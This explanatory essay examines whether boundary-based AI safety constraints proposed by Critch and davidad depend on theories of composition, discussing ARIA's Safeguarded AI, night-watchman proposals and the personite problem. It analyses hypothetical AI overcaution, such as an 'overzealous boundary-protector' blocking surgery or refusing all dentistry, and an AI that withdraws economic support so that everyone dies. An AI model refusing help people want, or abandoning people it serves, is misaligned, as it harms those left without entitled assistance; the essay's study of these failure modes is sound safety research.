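# Whether boundary-based AI safety constraints can stay neutral on the metaphysics of composition

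## Boundary-based constraints and the question of composition

Boundary-based constraints are proposed safety rules that forbid an advanced AI system to cross certain boundaries without permission, or require it to limit such crossings. A boundary here is whatever separates the inside of a protected thing from the rest of the world, such as a person's skin, a cell's membrane or a country's border. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, and David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes under the name davidad, developed the idea from 2022 onwards, mostly in essays and discussions on internet forums. The idea is attractive because a rule against crossing people's boundaries might be short enough to write down for a machine, which nobody has managed to do for the whole of human morality.

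The rule assumes that the world contains things with an inside and an outside. Philosophers disagree about this as part of a long argument over composition, the relation between some things and the whole they make up. Some conclude that, strictly speaking, there are no patients, fences or countries, only very small things in various arrangements. Whether an engineer can ignore the dispute depends on how the rule works and what is supposed to justify it.

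### The surgeon's blade

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a 2024 forum dialogue, davidad considers a surgeon who cuts into a patient's skin to remove a tumour. Under the most basic version of the rule, the cut is a violent boundary violation, so an AI surgeon may not make it. An AI assigned to guard people's boundaries would have to stop a human surgeon from making it, and davidad points out that the patient could do nothing to hold back such an "overzealous boundary-protector". The tumour violates nothing, because it grows inside the boundary. Davidad accepts this consequence. Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin's explanation of his plan, excerpted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), reports his view that the plan would probably not save people from cancer, though it would cover violence and pandemics.

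A rule that forbids only crossings without permission allows surgery on a patient who agrees to it. Davidad credits Critch with a more ambitious version of this approach, which he calls boundary protocols. He would prefer it to his own scheme if someone could supply the mathematics, but in 2024 he did not see how to. In the comments under the compilation, a defender of the idea says that consent removes the conflict in the surgeon case but does not cancel a violation in many other cases. An unconscious patient cannot consent, so a rule with no further clause would forbid the operation.

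### What the proposal covers

Critch defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of a physical or abstract space. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a digital firewall, the separation between two social groups, and a national border. He does not mean just any "arbitrary constraint or social norm". His formal version uses Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that, once known, make the inside and outside of a system statistically independent. Critch came to the subject from game theory. In the introduction to his *«Boundaries» Sequence*, he says that the foundations of game theory are missing an idea, that this leads to gaps in approaches to AI alignment, and that those gaps contribute to existential risk.

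Davidad has a narrower aim. He writes in the 2024 dialogue that he wants to formalise injunctions against doing harm and disrespecting autonomy and, at the most ambitious, against excluding humans from cooperation. He takes this division from the moral philosopher Garrett Cullity. He cares about the boundaries of moral patients, beings whose interests count morally in their own right. These are humans first, animals and plants to some degree, and perhaps nations and institutions.

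A reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* asked davidad what counts as crossing a boundary and listed some awkward cases. Davidad replied that a boundary is a division within a causal model, not a surface in space, and that an action crosses it by causing changes that the model of normal interaction between a person and the world does not predict. In his view, ordinary speech does not cross anyone's boundary, even if it distracts them. Enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are inside probably does. Destroying all their food almost surely does not, and withholding a cure from a dying person definitely does not, because an omission has no effect relative to doing nothing. He could not settle whether advertising crosses a boundary, and he called this a weak point of the concept. On these answers, the constraint requires much less than ordinary decency does.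 Davidad concedes this and would add a few positive goals, such as clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere.

His reason for thinking so thin a rule might still be worth having is the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerning duty and prohibition). It comes from a December 2022 draft by davidad. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* describes an AI that plans with a model of the world that humans can understand. Each plan leads to a trajectory, a possible course of events over a finite time, which people then score on a set of features. The score of a trajectory τ on a feature f is never above zero, written f(τ) ≤ 0, and zero is the best score. For the patient, one feature might be zero as long as nothing enters the body without permission, and fall further below zero the worse the intrusion.

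The hypothesis is that there is a set of such features, intelligible to humans, for which keeping them all near zero makes existential safety highly probable, and that technology within reach can keep them there. Davidad wants a property less demanding than everything humanity would endorse on reflection, but more demanding than "don't kill everyone". He compares it to protecting your hearing, which requires a limit on the sound level but no theory of music.

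He offered this as a conjecture he found plausible, and critics have disputed its first claim. One commenter under the compilation imagines an AI that runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everyone dies, although the AI has crossed no boundary. Davidad's list of positive goals partly answers this objection, and the idea's defender in the same thread replies that an AI that had promised its support would be guilty of theft. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* raises a harder case, in which someone hurts a man without touching his boundary by creating minds he would care about and tormenting them, and never tells him. A list of goals such as clean water and food doesn't cover this case. The hypothesis might survive as a claim about extinction, which is how davidad frames it, but fail as an account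 of safety.

### Where the work stands in 2026

Davidad later brought his plan to ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and directed its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme is not now building boundary-based constraints, although the older essays might suggest that it is. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025), davidad said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that ARIA had therefore dropped a planned strand of machine-learning research. He has since become the programme's technical advisor, and Nora Ammann directs it.

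Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) describes the current plan, which is to let AI agents produce software and mathematical models with machine-checked proofs, starting with cybersecurity. The programme ends in 2027. Ammann does not propose protecting people's boundaries, but one of her proposals closely parallels part of the older thinking. A specification may cap the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened had the system done nothing. ARIA's programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, lists a total budget of £59 million and eight projects, together worth £22 million, on proofs for production software and hardware. ARIA's open funding call, under the same title, is for more work of this kind. Someone else would have to write a boundary specification, which could one day use these tools.

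The most similar recent proposals are about keeping the peace. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), the alignment researcher Eric Neyman proposes a superintelligent system that would only prevent invasions, large-scale bioterror and the rise of rivals that could disable it. It would leave one-off murders to the police. Neyman learned after writing it that Eric Drexler and Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar idea in 2022. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, extends the idea to outer space. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry such a system, which would enforce property rights and prevent the destruction of the universe and the creation of astronomical suffering.

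These proposals protect borders and holdings rather than skins, and their boundaries are clearly human-made. Neyman considers a negotiated exception for Taiwan to win China's support. Which borders the system guards would then depend on bargaining between governments rather than on any discovery about nature.

### Forbidding crossings and counting them

Boundary-based constraints come in two forms. A prohibiting rule forbids the AI to cross a protected boundary without permission, whatever good might come of it. A minimising rule requires the AI to keep the number of crossings, including those by others, as low as it can.

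The two rules conflict when one boundary crossing can prevent others. Suppose a man carries a dangerous infection, refuses an injection, and will infect five people without it. The prohibiting rule forbids the AI to inject him, but the minimising rule requires it, because one unwanted injection is fewer crossings than five unwanted infections. In the discussion under the compilation, the idea's defender turns to minimising net violations to handle hard cases, then backs away because it is too close to utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the best total outcome.

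Davidad's writings contain both tendencies. His requirement that certain features stay near zero over a whole trajectory makes the AI answerable for what anyone does to anyone. But in a footnote to the 2022 draft he adds that, for a fixed period after the system starts work, only the effect of its own actions would count, which brings the scheme closer to a prohibition. He has also sketched a night watchman that evaluates the world by the citizen whose boundaries suffer the worst violation. This design does not add violations together, but it still needs a list of citizens.

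To obey the minimising rule, an AI needs to know how many protected boundaries an action crosses, not just whether it crosses any, as a prohibition would require. That number may depend on how many bounded things there are, so the need to count matters for the question of composition.

### When do parts make up a whole?

Peter van Inwagen gave the philosophical question its standard form in 1990. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) words his special composition question as "under what conditions do some objects compose something?" The answers fall into three families: never, always and sometimes.

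Philosophers who answer "never" are called mereological nihilists. They typically believe in countless tiny things without parts, called simples, and deny that these ever compose anything further. They would say that on the operating table there are simples arranged patientwise, but no patient. On their view the blade is also only simples arranged bladewise, and when it cuts, some of these push between some of the simples arranged patientwise.

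Universalists answer that things always compose a single object, however scattered they are. On this view, the patient exists, but so do the object made of the patient and the operating table and the object made of the patient's left hand and the surgeon's right shoe. Universalism by itself does not settle which of these objects is a person.

On the third family of views, some things compose a whole and others do not. Van Inwagen, an organicist, holds that things compose something if and only if their activities constitute a life, so the patient exists but the scalpel, the table and the hospital do not. Conservatives accept roughly the objects that people ordinarily take to exist, including the patient, the scalpel and the table, but not an object made of a hand and a distant shoe.

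Most people would say that objects sometimes compose a larger whole and sometimes don't, but this view faces a well-known difficulty, the argument from vagueness. Suppose a skin graft slowly becomes part of a patient, so that the graft and the body compose nothing at the start and something at the end. Either the new whole appears at an exact moment, or there is a period in which it is indeterminate whether it has appeared. An exact moment looks arbitrary, since nothing relevant changes from one second to the next. Indeterminacy looks worse, since it would leave unsettled how many objects there are, and a number of objects can be stated in purely logical vocabulary that seems to contain nothing vague. So, on this argument, composition happens always or never. Philosophers have replied to each step. An organicist, for instance, might look for a sharp line at the beginning of a life, but lives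 seem to begin gradually too. The dispute is unlikely to be settled soon enough for AI developers to wait for the outcome.

Whether a patient exists is also a separate question from where the patient ends. The main distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boundary* (2004) is between natural boundaries, which follow some physical break between a thing and its surroundings, and artificial ones, which people draw. The line between Maryland and Pennsylvania is artificial, while skin seems natural. Up close, however, the surface of any body is an idealised outline around a swarm of particles. Someone can therefore believe that patients exist and still hold that people partly determine where their edges are. A nihilist can agree that chemistry and density change abruptly at the skin while denying that the skin encloses any whole.

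### Two senses of neutrality

"Neutral on composition" can mean two things. A constraint is verdict-neutral if it forbids the same actions whichever answer to the special composition question is true. It is reason-neutral if its justification does not depend on any answer to that question. Both terms were coined for this report.

One can test for the first by holding the physical facts fixed, changing the answer about composition, and checking whether any action moves from forbidden to permitted or the reverse.

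A nihilist would restate the rule "do not push a blade through this patient's skin without permission" in terms of simples arranged skinwise and simples arranged patientwise, but it would still forbid the same hand movement. The rule "cross as few boundaries of existing things as possible", taken literally, has different results depending on which view of composition is true. If nihilism is true, there are no wholes to have boundaries, so every possible action crosses zero boundaries and the rule allows the AI to cut anyone. If universalism is true, a single incision crosses the boundary of the patient, of the patient's arm, and of a vast number of gerrymandered objects that have the arm as a part. An organicist counts the patient and any living cells the blade opens. As worded, the second rule fails the test of neutrality, though it is open to argument whether anyone has to read it so literally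 or could repair it with a list of the things to count.

The reasons for a rule need separate attention because two people can defend the same rule differently. One might defend the ban on unwanted cutting because it hurts and the patient said no, and another because organisms are the only true wholes in nature and deserve protection as such. Both forbid exactly the same cuts, but if organicism were refuted, only the second defence would fail. A rule can also have metaphysically neutral reasons and still give verdicts that depend on metaphysics. Governments could adopt the literal counting rule by treaty, purely for the sake of peace, and its verdicts would still depend on which theory of composition is true.

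### Three things the constraint might rest on

If someone asks why the rule should follow the patient's skin and not some other line, three kinds of answer are available.

The first appeals to metaphysics, holding that the boundary exists in nature and the rule follows it. Critch leans this way when he writes that boundaries are probably better able than preferences or utility functions to "carve reality at the joints", Plato's image for concepts that follow natural divisions. Davidad speaks of a natural abstraction and of the "natural boundaries" of humans. Neither takes up the special composition question in these passages, and causal separation, which Critch's definition requires, is not obviously the same as composition.

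Another answer is convention, a shared human practice of treating something as one thing, whether or not it has a natural boundary. A commenter on the 2024 dialogue argues that property and the sovereignty of towns need boundaries that culture, custom and local law choose from several candidates, and that an AI built to match boundaries the law already protects would be easier to deploy. The law also protects bodies, and the same commenter suspects that some questions about them have no single intuitive answer either, such as when a fetus gets its own boundary, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much alcohol you can serve a guest before violating theirs.

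The remaining candidate is tracking, an AI system's reliable identification of a boundary, including in situations unlike its training. On this approach, a developer builds the constraint on boundaries that a system can learn to find and keep identifying. In the dialogue, davidad considered two ways to do this. One is to "bake in" a concept of boundaries at the level that governs what categories the AI can form, so that it tends to recognise people. The other is to have humans help build the AI's model of the world from plain causes and effects, then mark the boundaries afterwards. He leaned towards the second, since he mainly intended to have humans help build the model and thought that marking the boundaries afterwards might be just as easy. He added that both options still needed more thought.

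He wants either one to provide a safety property that still applies when the AI's categories are alien to ours and keep changing. Researchers call a change in a system's basic categories an ontology shift. Davidad allows that an AI might model people's insides so well that it no longer naturally sees them as agents, but as something like the scripted characters in a video game. His interlocutor goes further and suggests that a detailed enough brain scan, with the power to simulate it, would make the boundary disappear from the AI's point of view, even though the person's skin would still be in the same place.

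## Philosophical arguments for and against neutrality

Doctors, judges and police officers protect people's bodies without answering van Inwagen's question of when several things compose a further thing. Several philosophers have argued that moral and legal practice can do without such answers, and a designer of boundary-based constraints could borrow their arguments. Their opponents reply that what exists affects whom a rule protects and what counts as harming them.

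### The case that practice needs no answer

The political philosopher John Rawls made an early argument of this kind in *The Independence of Moral Theory* (1975). By moral theory he meant comparing whole moral outlooks, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, with one another and with the judgements people make on reflection. He thought much of this work could go ahead before philosophers settled questions about meaning, knowledge and the mind. One of his examples was personal identity, the question of what makes someone the same person over time. In his view, the philosophy of mind does not show which moral outlook is correct, because each outlook has its own standard for how much continuity a person needs. Utilitarianism requires less than a Kantian view does.

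On this approach, a designer could decide what a rule about skin should forbid by checking drafts of it against considered judgements about surgery, assault and neglect. She would not have to decide first whether patients are composite objects. The constraint would then be reason-neutral. It might still not be verdict-neutral, because a principle that passes this check could require an AI to count objects, and theories of composition disagree about how many objects there are.

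In *Justice as Fairness: Political not Metaphysical* (1985), Rawls added a political argument. Citizens of a free country will always disagree about religion and philosophy, yet the same basic institutions have power over all of them. The public justification of those institutions should therefore use ideas that citizens can share and avoid disputed metaphysics as far as possible. Rawls described persons as free and equal citizens and left open what they ultimately are. He expected critics to say that even this description presupposes some metaphysics, and he answered in a footnote that any such presuppositions are perhaps too general to favour any of the traditional views.

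This argument also supports reason-neutrality, at least for the reasons that a government or company gives in public. It fits composition imperfectly, because Rawls was worried about disagreements that have split societies, and disagreement about composition has not split any. His footnote is also less reassuring here, since a nihilist speaking strictly would say that there are no citizens, unless citizens have no parts.

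The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that judges often agree on the outcome of a case, and on a low-level principle that supports it, while disagreeing about the deeper theory. He thought this was usually good, because people with limited time and deep disagreements have to decide cases together, and this lets them do so without giving up their basic convictions. Similarly, a Buddhist who doubts that selves exist and an organicist who thinks organisms are the only wholes could both accept a rule against cutting people open without their consent.

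A rule adopted without agreement on the reasons for it has no official justification for a metaphysician to refute, so it is reason-neutral even if every signatory has a metaphysical reason of their own. But its verdicts are safe only where the signatories' theories happen to agree. Sunstein accepted that people can converge on something unjust, and that they may need more theory when they no longer converge. Agreement on a boundary-based constraint might run out quite soon, because scanning a brain into a computer has no legal precedent, unlike stabbing, which judges have ruled on for centuries.

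The philosopher Mark Johnston once held a view, which he called minimalism, that would give the designer more than either of these. *Johnston versus Johnston* (Kowalczyk 2022) sets out this view and Johnston's later doubts about it. Johnston wrote in 1992 that ordinary practice has "given no crucial hostages to metaphysical fortune". On this view, people may believe that they have souls, or a freedom outside the causal order, but their concern for one another does not rest on these beliefs and can stay as it is if the beliefs are false.

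Johnston defended this against Derek Parfit, who imagined a machine that scans and destroys a man's body on Earth and builds a replica on Mars with all his memories and intentions. Parfit thought it trivial, in itself, whether a brain or a scanner carries the man's psychology forward. He concluded that if personal identity depends on something so trivial, identity is not what matters in survival. Johnston argued instead that because our continued existence matters and requires a working brain, the brain matters too, even if it would seem unimportant considered alone. Kowalczyk compares this with pain. If pain turned out to be the firing of one type of nerve fibre, and a slightly thicker type did something else, then a fibre's thickness would matter because it determined whether there was pain, although it would seem unimportant by itself.

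A defender of the patient's skin as a boundary could argue in the same way. The physical facts that mark off a body may look arbitrary at the scale of molecules, but they matter if the patient matters. Minimalism offers the strongest form of reason-neutrality, since on this view the justification never contained any metaphysics to remove. But minimalism is a claim about what ordinary practice presupposes, so one can test it against particular practices.

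Anthropic's constitution for its Claude AI models, published in January 2026, avoids a disputed question in much this way. Anthropic leaves open the ultimate status of ethics. It uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary meanings, with whatever status the correct theory of ethics gives them, and observes that people can try to be good without settling the matter first. This question is about ethics, not composition, so the constitution illustrates the method but isn't evidence that it would work for boundaries. The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions that have the form of the prohibiting rule, since they limit what Claude itself may do and do not direct it to prevent everyone else from doing the same.

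### Bailey and Brenner on why composition matters

Bailey and Brenner argue in *Why composition matters* that disputes about whether there are composite objects are substantive, because they have substantive consequences and any dispute with such consequences is itself substantive. They are answering critics who consider the dispute idle, like the question of whether the number of electrons in the universe is odd, on which nothing depends. The philosophers James Maclaurin and Heather Dyke, for example, say that the dispute might matter to a small group of academics and their students. Bailey and Brenner compare it to Gregor Mendel's experiments on pea plants, which might have interested only pea growers if they had not revealed how inheritance works.

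Bailey and Brenner's most practical example begins with animalism, the view that each of us is a human organism. Organisms, if they exist, almost certainly have parts, so if nothing has parts, there are no organisms and animalism is false. If animalism is true, you probably shouldn't expect to survive teletransportation, because the machine sends information and leaves the organism behind. Nor should you be confident of surviving the death of your body by "uploading" your mind to a computer. They add in a footnote that if uploading becomes cheap, the metaphysics of material objects might become as practically important as fuel economy.

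This is a problem for verdict-neutrality. If an AI offers a dying patient a scan that will destroy her brain, she might agree because she expects to wake up inside the computer. A rule against crossing boundaries without permission lets the AI proceed if her permission is valid. But if she is an organism, she has agreed to her own death while believing she would survive, and few doctors would accept consent based on that mistake. So whether the rule allows the scan depends on whether she is an organism.

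The patient's case depends less directly on the special composition question. Someone can believe in organisms and deny that we are organisms, so accepting composition doesn't settle the case. Denying composition rules out one reason for refusing the scan but leaves others. Bailey and Brenner need only the weaker claim that the answers bear on each other, and they claim no more than that.

Critics of neutrality can also cite pregnancy. Don Marquis's well-known argument against abortion is that it deprives a fetus of a future like ours. This requires the fetus to be the same individual as the later person, which is easiest to believe if persons are organisms. Philosophers also dispute whether a fetus is part of its mother. Bailey and Brenner doubt that this dispute should affect the ethics of abortion, but it would affect a rule written in terms of boundaries. If the fetus is part of its mother,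 an AI might treat an operation on it as happening inside her boundary and ask only for her permission.

Metaphysics can also undermine the reasons for a rule. Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian Buddhist, argued that a person is not a real thing over and above a stream of experiences, just as an army or a queue is not a real thing over and above its members. He concluded that suffering belongs to nobody, so we should prevent it simply because it is suffering, and we have no reason to prevent our own while neglecting other people's. A designer who accepted this would find it hard to explain why one man's refusal should stop an AI from injecting him to spare five others. The natural rule for her would be to minimise suffering wherever it occurs.

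Bailey and Brenner do not claim that nihilism about composition entails this conclusion, since we might be souls without parts. They also note that Buddhists who deny selves have traditionally distinguished ultimate from conventional truth. On this view, there is ultimately no patient, but it is conventionally true that there is one, so a rule about patients could operate at the conventional level. This would preserve most of the verdicts, but it would not restore the idea that a person's separateness is a deep fact that gives their refusal its force.

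A critic can reply that none of these phenomena requires composite objects. Van Inwagen holds that much ordinary talk about composites can be true without them, just as you can truly say that the Sun moved behind the elms even though it was the Earth that moved. A nihilist could then ask whether the simples arranged patientwise will be followed by others suitably connected with them, and so discuss uploading without assuming that a patient exists. Bailey and Brenner invent a Professor Unmoved to represent this critic and say they do not aim to refute him. They suspect that he disagrees with believers in composite objects more than with the claim that the dispute matters.

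These arguments also leave open whether the question of composition can be answered. Their conclusion, that the truth about composition is important, could hold even if nobody ever finds out what that truth is. An engineer who accepts this has, if anything, a stronger reason to look for rules that depend less on the answer.

### Ann and Ben

The cases so far depend on what a person is. The number of persons can matter too, as an example invented for this report is meant to show. An AI is driving a vehicle whose brakes have failed. It can only steer into Ann or into Ben, and the injury would be the same either way.

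Ann's edge is fuzzy. A flake of skin is about to fall from her arm, and some of its atoms neither clearly belong to her nor clearly do not. Each way of including some of the doubtful atoms and leaving out the rest gives a slightly different collection. With *n* doubtful atoms there are 2ⁿ collections, so ten atoms give 1,024 and three give 8. Let Ann, in round figures, have 1,000 candidates and Ben 10. (Real people have vastly more loose atoms than this, and the gap between two of them could be enormous.)

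Suppose that each of these collections composes something, and that each resulting thing is a person. Steering into Ann then crosses the boundaries of 1,000 persons, and steering into Ben crosses those of 10. Under a rule that minimises crossings, the AI steers into Ben and hurts him because he has about seven fewer loose atoms.

A rule that prohibits crossings forbids both. The table gives the results under three assumptions about what exists, with each rule read literally.

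| What exists | Persons hit with Ann | Persons hit with Ben | Minimising rule | Prohibiting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has parts, and so there are no persons | 0 | 0 | No preference | Forbids neither |
| One candidate in each place is a person | 1 | 1 | No preference | Forbids both |
| Every candidate is a person | 1,000 | 10 | Picks Ben | Forbids both |

The nihilist in the top row can reach the middle row's verdict by restating the prohibition in terms of simples arranged personwise. The prohibition then gives the same verdict in every row, but the minimising rule still gives different verdicts in the middle and bottom rows.

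However, the prohibition gives little help to an AI that has to steer somewhere, because it leaves no permitted option. The designer therefore has to add a clause for emergencies, and if that clause is "then do the least damage", the AI has to count again. The designer could avoid this by telling the AI to brake as hard as it can in its present lane, or to choose at random.

The bottom row doesn't follow from universalism alone, because universalism leaves open which objects are persons. It also requires that every candidate for being Ann is a person, which Dorr and Hawthorne (2024) reject in *Personites, Plenitude, and Intrinsicality*. They accept a multitude of objects that nearly coincide with any given person and are just as fundamental as that person, but they think that only one of them is a person.

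It may seem miraculous that the word "person" should apply to exactly one of so many similar things. Dorr and Hawthorne reply that the phrase "identical to Mark Johnston" does just that. By classical logic, only one thing is identical to Mark Johnston, however many similar things surround him. The phrase can apply to only one object even if it is so vague that nobody can say which. If "person" works the same way, Ann and Ben count for one each.

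A designer does not need this argument to succeed. She could instruct the AI to count candidates that overlap almost completely as one when applying the rule. David Lewis, who took seriously the idea that a single cat contains many almost identical cats, thought that we can count in roughly this way in everyday life. She could also have the AI minimise suffering instead of boundary crossings, and treat suffering like mass. If a woman consists of 1,000 overlapping objects that each weigh 60 kilograms, she still weighs 60 kilograms, not 60,000, and perhaps her pain does not add up across them either. Both repairs make the verdict neutral by stipulation, and someone who sincerely believed that there were a thousand persons would want a reason for not counting 999 of them.

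### Personites

Ann's candidates differ at their edges in space, but similar candidates that differ in time also cause problems for the prohibiting rule. On a popular view of persistence, a person has different parts at different times, as a road has different parts in different places. You at noon today are a person-stage, one short part of something that lasts for decades. Stages belong to the same person if overlapping chains of memory, intention and other psychological links connect them. Kowalczyk, following Parfit, calls this connection "relation R". A person is then the longest possible run of stages related in this way.

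The difficulty comes from objects that exist for only part of a person's life. The generous answer to the composition question has a temporal version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls diachronic universalism, on which there is, roughly, an object for every filled region of space and time. One such object began when you did and will end at midnight. It has your face and your memories, and if you have a toothache, it apparently has one too. Johnston named such objects personites.

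Eric Olson used the word "subpeople" for beings that coincide with us for only part of our lives. In *Ethics and the generous ontology* (2010), he argued that subpeople appear to have moral status and that their interests seem to clash with ours. Making a sacrifice today for the sake of tomorrow may be in your interest, but not in the interest of a being that coincides with you only today. One might object that there is no clash because a subperson's interests derive from those of the person it coincides with. Olson replied that our own interests would then probably derive from those of other beings that coincide with us. Even if a subperson's interests derive from those of a longer-lived being, it is hard to be sure that you are that being.

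Johnston gave a more formal argument that personites have moral status if persons do. It has four premises:

1. Persons have moral status.
2. Moral status is intrinsic, which means that a being has it because of what it is like in itself, and not because of what surrounds it.
3. If a property is intrinsic, any exact duplicate of a thing that has it also has it.
4. Every personite is an exact duplicate of some possible person.

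To see the point of the last premise, imagine a woman exactly like you until midnight, when she dies. Nobody would dispute that she is a person with moral status. Your personite that ends at midnight is just like her, except that further stages come after it. By the other premises, it has moral status too.

Much ordinary conduct then looks deeply wrong. In one of Johnston's examples, a man spends a month on a gruelling Hungarian course to enjoy three months in Budapest. Many of his personites do the grammar drills but cease to exist before the trip. In another example, a promise to meet a friend across a lake is also a promise to countless personites who will cease to exist before the friend gets there. A just punishment always falls partly on beings that did not exist when the crime took place.

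Johnston concludes that there are no personites, rather than accept that nobody should learn Hungarian. More ambitiously, he also concludes that the naturalistic picture of the world which seems to generate them is wrong. This bears on neutrality because Johnston, formerly a minimalist, now thinks ordinary ethics depends partly on metaphysics after all. We believe that moral progress has often consisted in extending protection to beings who turned out to be like us in the ways that matter. If an ontology implies that there are billions more such beings, that belief commits us to protecting them, which undermines much of the rest of ordinary ethics.

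### A visit to the dentist

The prohibiting rule says that an AI may not cross boundaries without permission. If a patient agrees on Monday to have a tooth drilled and an AI dentist drills it on Tuesday, the AI has done nothing wrong under this rule. The drilling hurts, but the tooth is fine afterwards and the patient is glad. Noonan uses a trip to the dentist as one of his examples in *Are Personites a Problem for Endurantists?* because a personite that ends on the day of the treatment suffers the pain but gets none of the benefit.

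Such a personite was present on Monday and spoke the words of consent just as the patient did, but Johnston argues that personites cannot give informed consent to what is happening to them. The patient said yes because she expected to enjoy a healthy tooth next month. The personite expected the same thing, but its expectation was false. A personite that began on Tuesday morning is in a worse position, since it said nothing on Monday.

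If the rule protects every being with moral status, the dentist must stop if personites exist and have that status, but may continue if there are no personites. The prohibition therefore fails the test of verdict-neutrality that it passed with Ann and Ben. A prohibition doesn't depend on how many beings are affected, as the minimising rule did, but the permission clause still makes its verdict depend on whether personites exist, because a single extra being who has not agreed is enough to forbid the treatment. Adding protected beings to a prohibition can never make it more permissive. Surgery, vaccination and haircuts would be forbidden for the same reason.

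This failure at least errs on the side of caution. Belief in personites would not lead the AI to assault anyone whom the ordinary rule protects, but it would lead the AI to refuse help that people want, which was also the problem with davidad's overzealous protector. An AI that refuses all dentistry is not catastrophic, but people would soon switch it off, and its safety rule would then protect nobody.

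### Replies to the personite problem

The simplest response is to deny that personites exist. Endurantists believe that a person is wholly present at each moment and has no temporal parts, so on their view there are no shorter runs of parts that could be personites. Johnston argues that naturalists cannot respond this way, because another community could, without error, have a stricter concept of a person on which nobody survives a great psychological change. The "persons" they talk about must therefore exist, and some of them are personites by our standards.

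In reply, Noonan asks us to imagine a community that speaks in a similar way about professors. For them, the Grote Professor at University College London is a single being who did not exist between 1982 and 1988, was Canadian for the next ten years and is now British. They could talk like this without error, but it would not follow that an intermittent being sits in the professor's chair and thinks the professor's thoughts. When people adopt a concept, they set the conditions a thing must meet to fall under it, but this does not settle whether something with a mind meets them. This seems right, and it blocks the inference from possible ways of speaking to actual beings that suffer. But a designer who relies on it has taken a side in metaphysics, so the constraint is no longer reason-neutral.

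Other replies accept that the short-lived objects exist but deny them moral status. Kowalczyk shows that Johnston's main argument proves too much. All of a cat except its tail is an exact duplicate of a possible tailless cat. If being a cat is intrinsic and duplicates share intrinsic properties, that part is a cat too, and so are the parts that leave out one whisker or one paw. Most of us would rather give up the principle that duplicates share intrinsic properties than accept that all these parts are cats. Kowalczyk suggests that a duplicate shares an intrinsic property unless it is a proper part of something that also has the property. On this view, a personite does not inherit a person's moral status, because it is a proper part of a person.

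He admits that he may not have found the right restriction. A misshapen cat can have an exact duplicate that is part of a normally shaped cat, and on his wording that part would count as a misshapen cat. Dorr and Hawthorne instead attack the fourth premise. They argue that being this very object is surely an intrinsic property, and that some personites could not possibly have been persons, so those personites do not share all their intrinsic properties with any possible person. They still regard Johnston's argument as a very serious problem for anyone who grants that personites have minds, and they see little hope for a view that adds conscious beings without also adding beings with moral status.

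Martin Montminy and Andrew Russo argue that we can accept personites with minds and moral status, a proposal Noonan (2025) rejects in *The personite problem remains*. On their view, the personite in the language class wants what the man wants, which is for him to have a good time in Budapest. He does, so the personite's wish is fulfilled and the drudgery is worthwhile. Noonan thinks the proposal depends on an unjustified change in how we interpret talk about a thing's future. He also offers cases where the wish is missing. A father makes his seven-year-old do her homework, and at 21 she lands a great job, but the carefree personite that ended on her eighth birthday probably did not want that job. An obese dog hates its diet and later benefits from it, but it is doubtful that the dog, or anything that coincided with it during the diet, had plans for a slimmer future.

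These cases matter more to a boundary-based constraint than Hungarian lessons do. Such a rule ought to protect small children, animals and unconscious patients, but this reply depends on forward-looking wishes, which they cannot supply, so it would not help an AI vet, for example.

Kowalczyk's other reply is the most useful one for a designer. Supposing that personites have the same moral status as persons, he proposes to rewrite the principles of ordinary ethics so that they refer to relation R instead of being the same person. On the usual principle, a later benefit fully compensates for an earlier burden if and only if the same person receives both. On the rewritten principle, it does so if and only if relation R connects the stage that bears the burden with the stage that gets the benefit. Similarly, a promise binds whoever is connected by R with the one who made it, however we group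 the stages into longer or shorter beings.

One can extend this to permission. A crossing on Tuesday is permissible if relation R connects the stage in the dentist's chair with the stage that agreed on Monday. The patient and each of her personites meet this condition. The gain next month compensates all of them, because R also links the stage in pain to the stage with the healthy tooth. The dentist may therefore drill whether or not personites exist. This comes close to a verdict-neutral prohibition, and Kowalczyk himself mentions that believers in personites could accept a ban on violent interference with person-stages.

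Johnston objects that the rewritten principles are biased, since a personite has to accept compensation that goes to another being while a person receives it directly. Kowalczyk answers with a case in which surgeons transplant the two halves of a man's brain into two bodies. On the leading accounts of this case, a benefit to someone else after the operation can compensate for a burden on the man before it, so persons are sometimes in the same position as personites.

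Rewriting the rule in terms of R changes it rather than merely restating it, because R comes in degrees. Kowalczyk describes a man who saves up in his twenties and can take one month's holiday at 35 or two months at 45. Around his fortieth birthday he has bouts of amnesia and changes of character, though not enough to make him someone else. If compensation depends on how strongly R holds, the shorter holiday may compensate his younger stages better than the longer one. Applied to consent, the same reasoning would make permission given before severe amnesia count for less after it. Some doctors might welcome that change for patients with dementia.

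*Self-Making and Subpeople* defends another response, that our beliefs about ourselves help to determine our boundaries. This is supposed to answer the worries about sacrifice, punishment and grief together. A constraint that relied on this view would have to account for the possibility that an AI could be persuasive enough to change those beliefs.

### Whether a way of speaking can matter

Kowalczyk finds a simpler problem behind the personite problem, which he calls the Person Problem. Why should it matter whether a burden and its reward fall within one person's life rather than within an arbitrary collection of stages taken from several people? The question doesn't depend on any particular view of persistence. If each of us were an immaterial soul without parts, we could still ask why a benefit must come to the same soul that suffered. Johnston has suggested that persons deserve respect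 because they are reflective beings who feel a demand to live according to their own idea of the good. Kowalczyk is not sure this is correct, but he observes that, if it is, it would also explain why whole lives matter and arbitrary slices of them do not.

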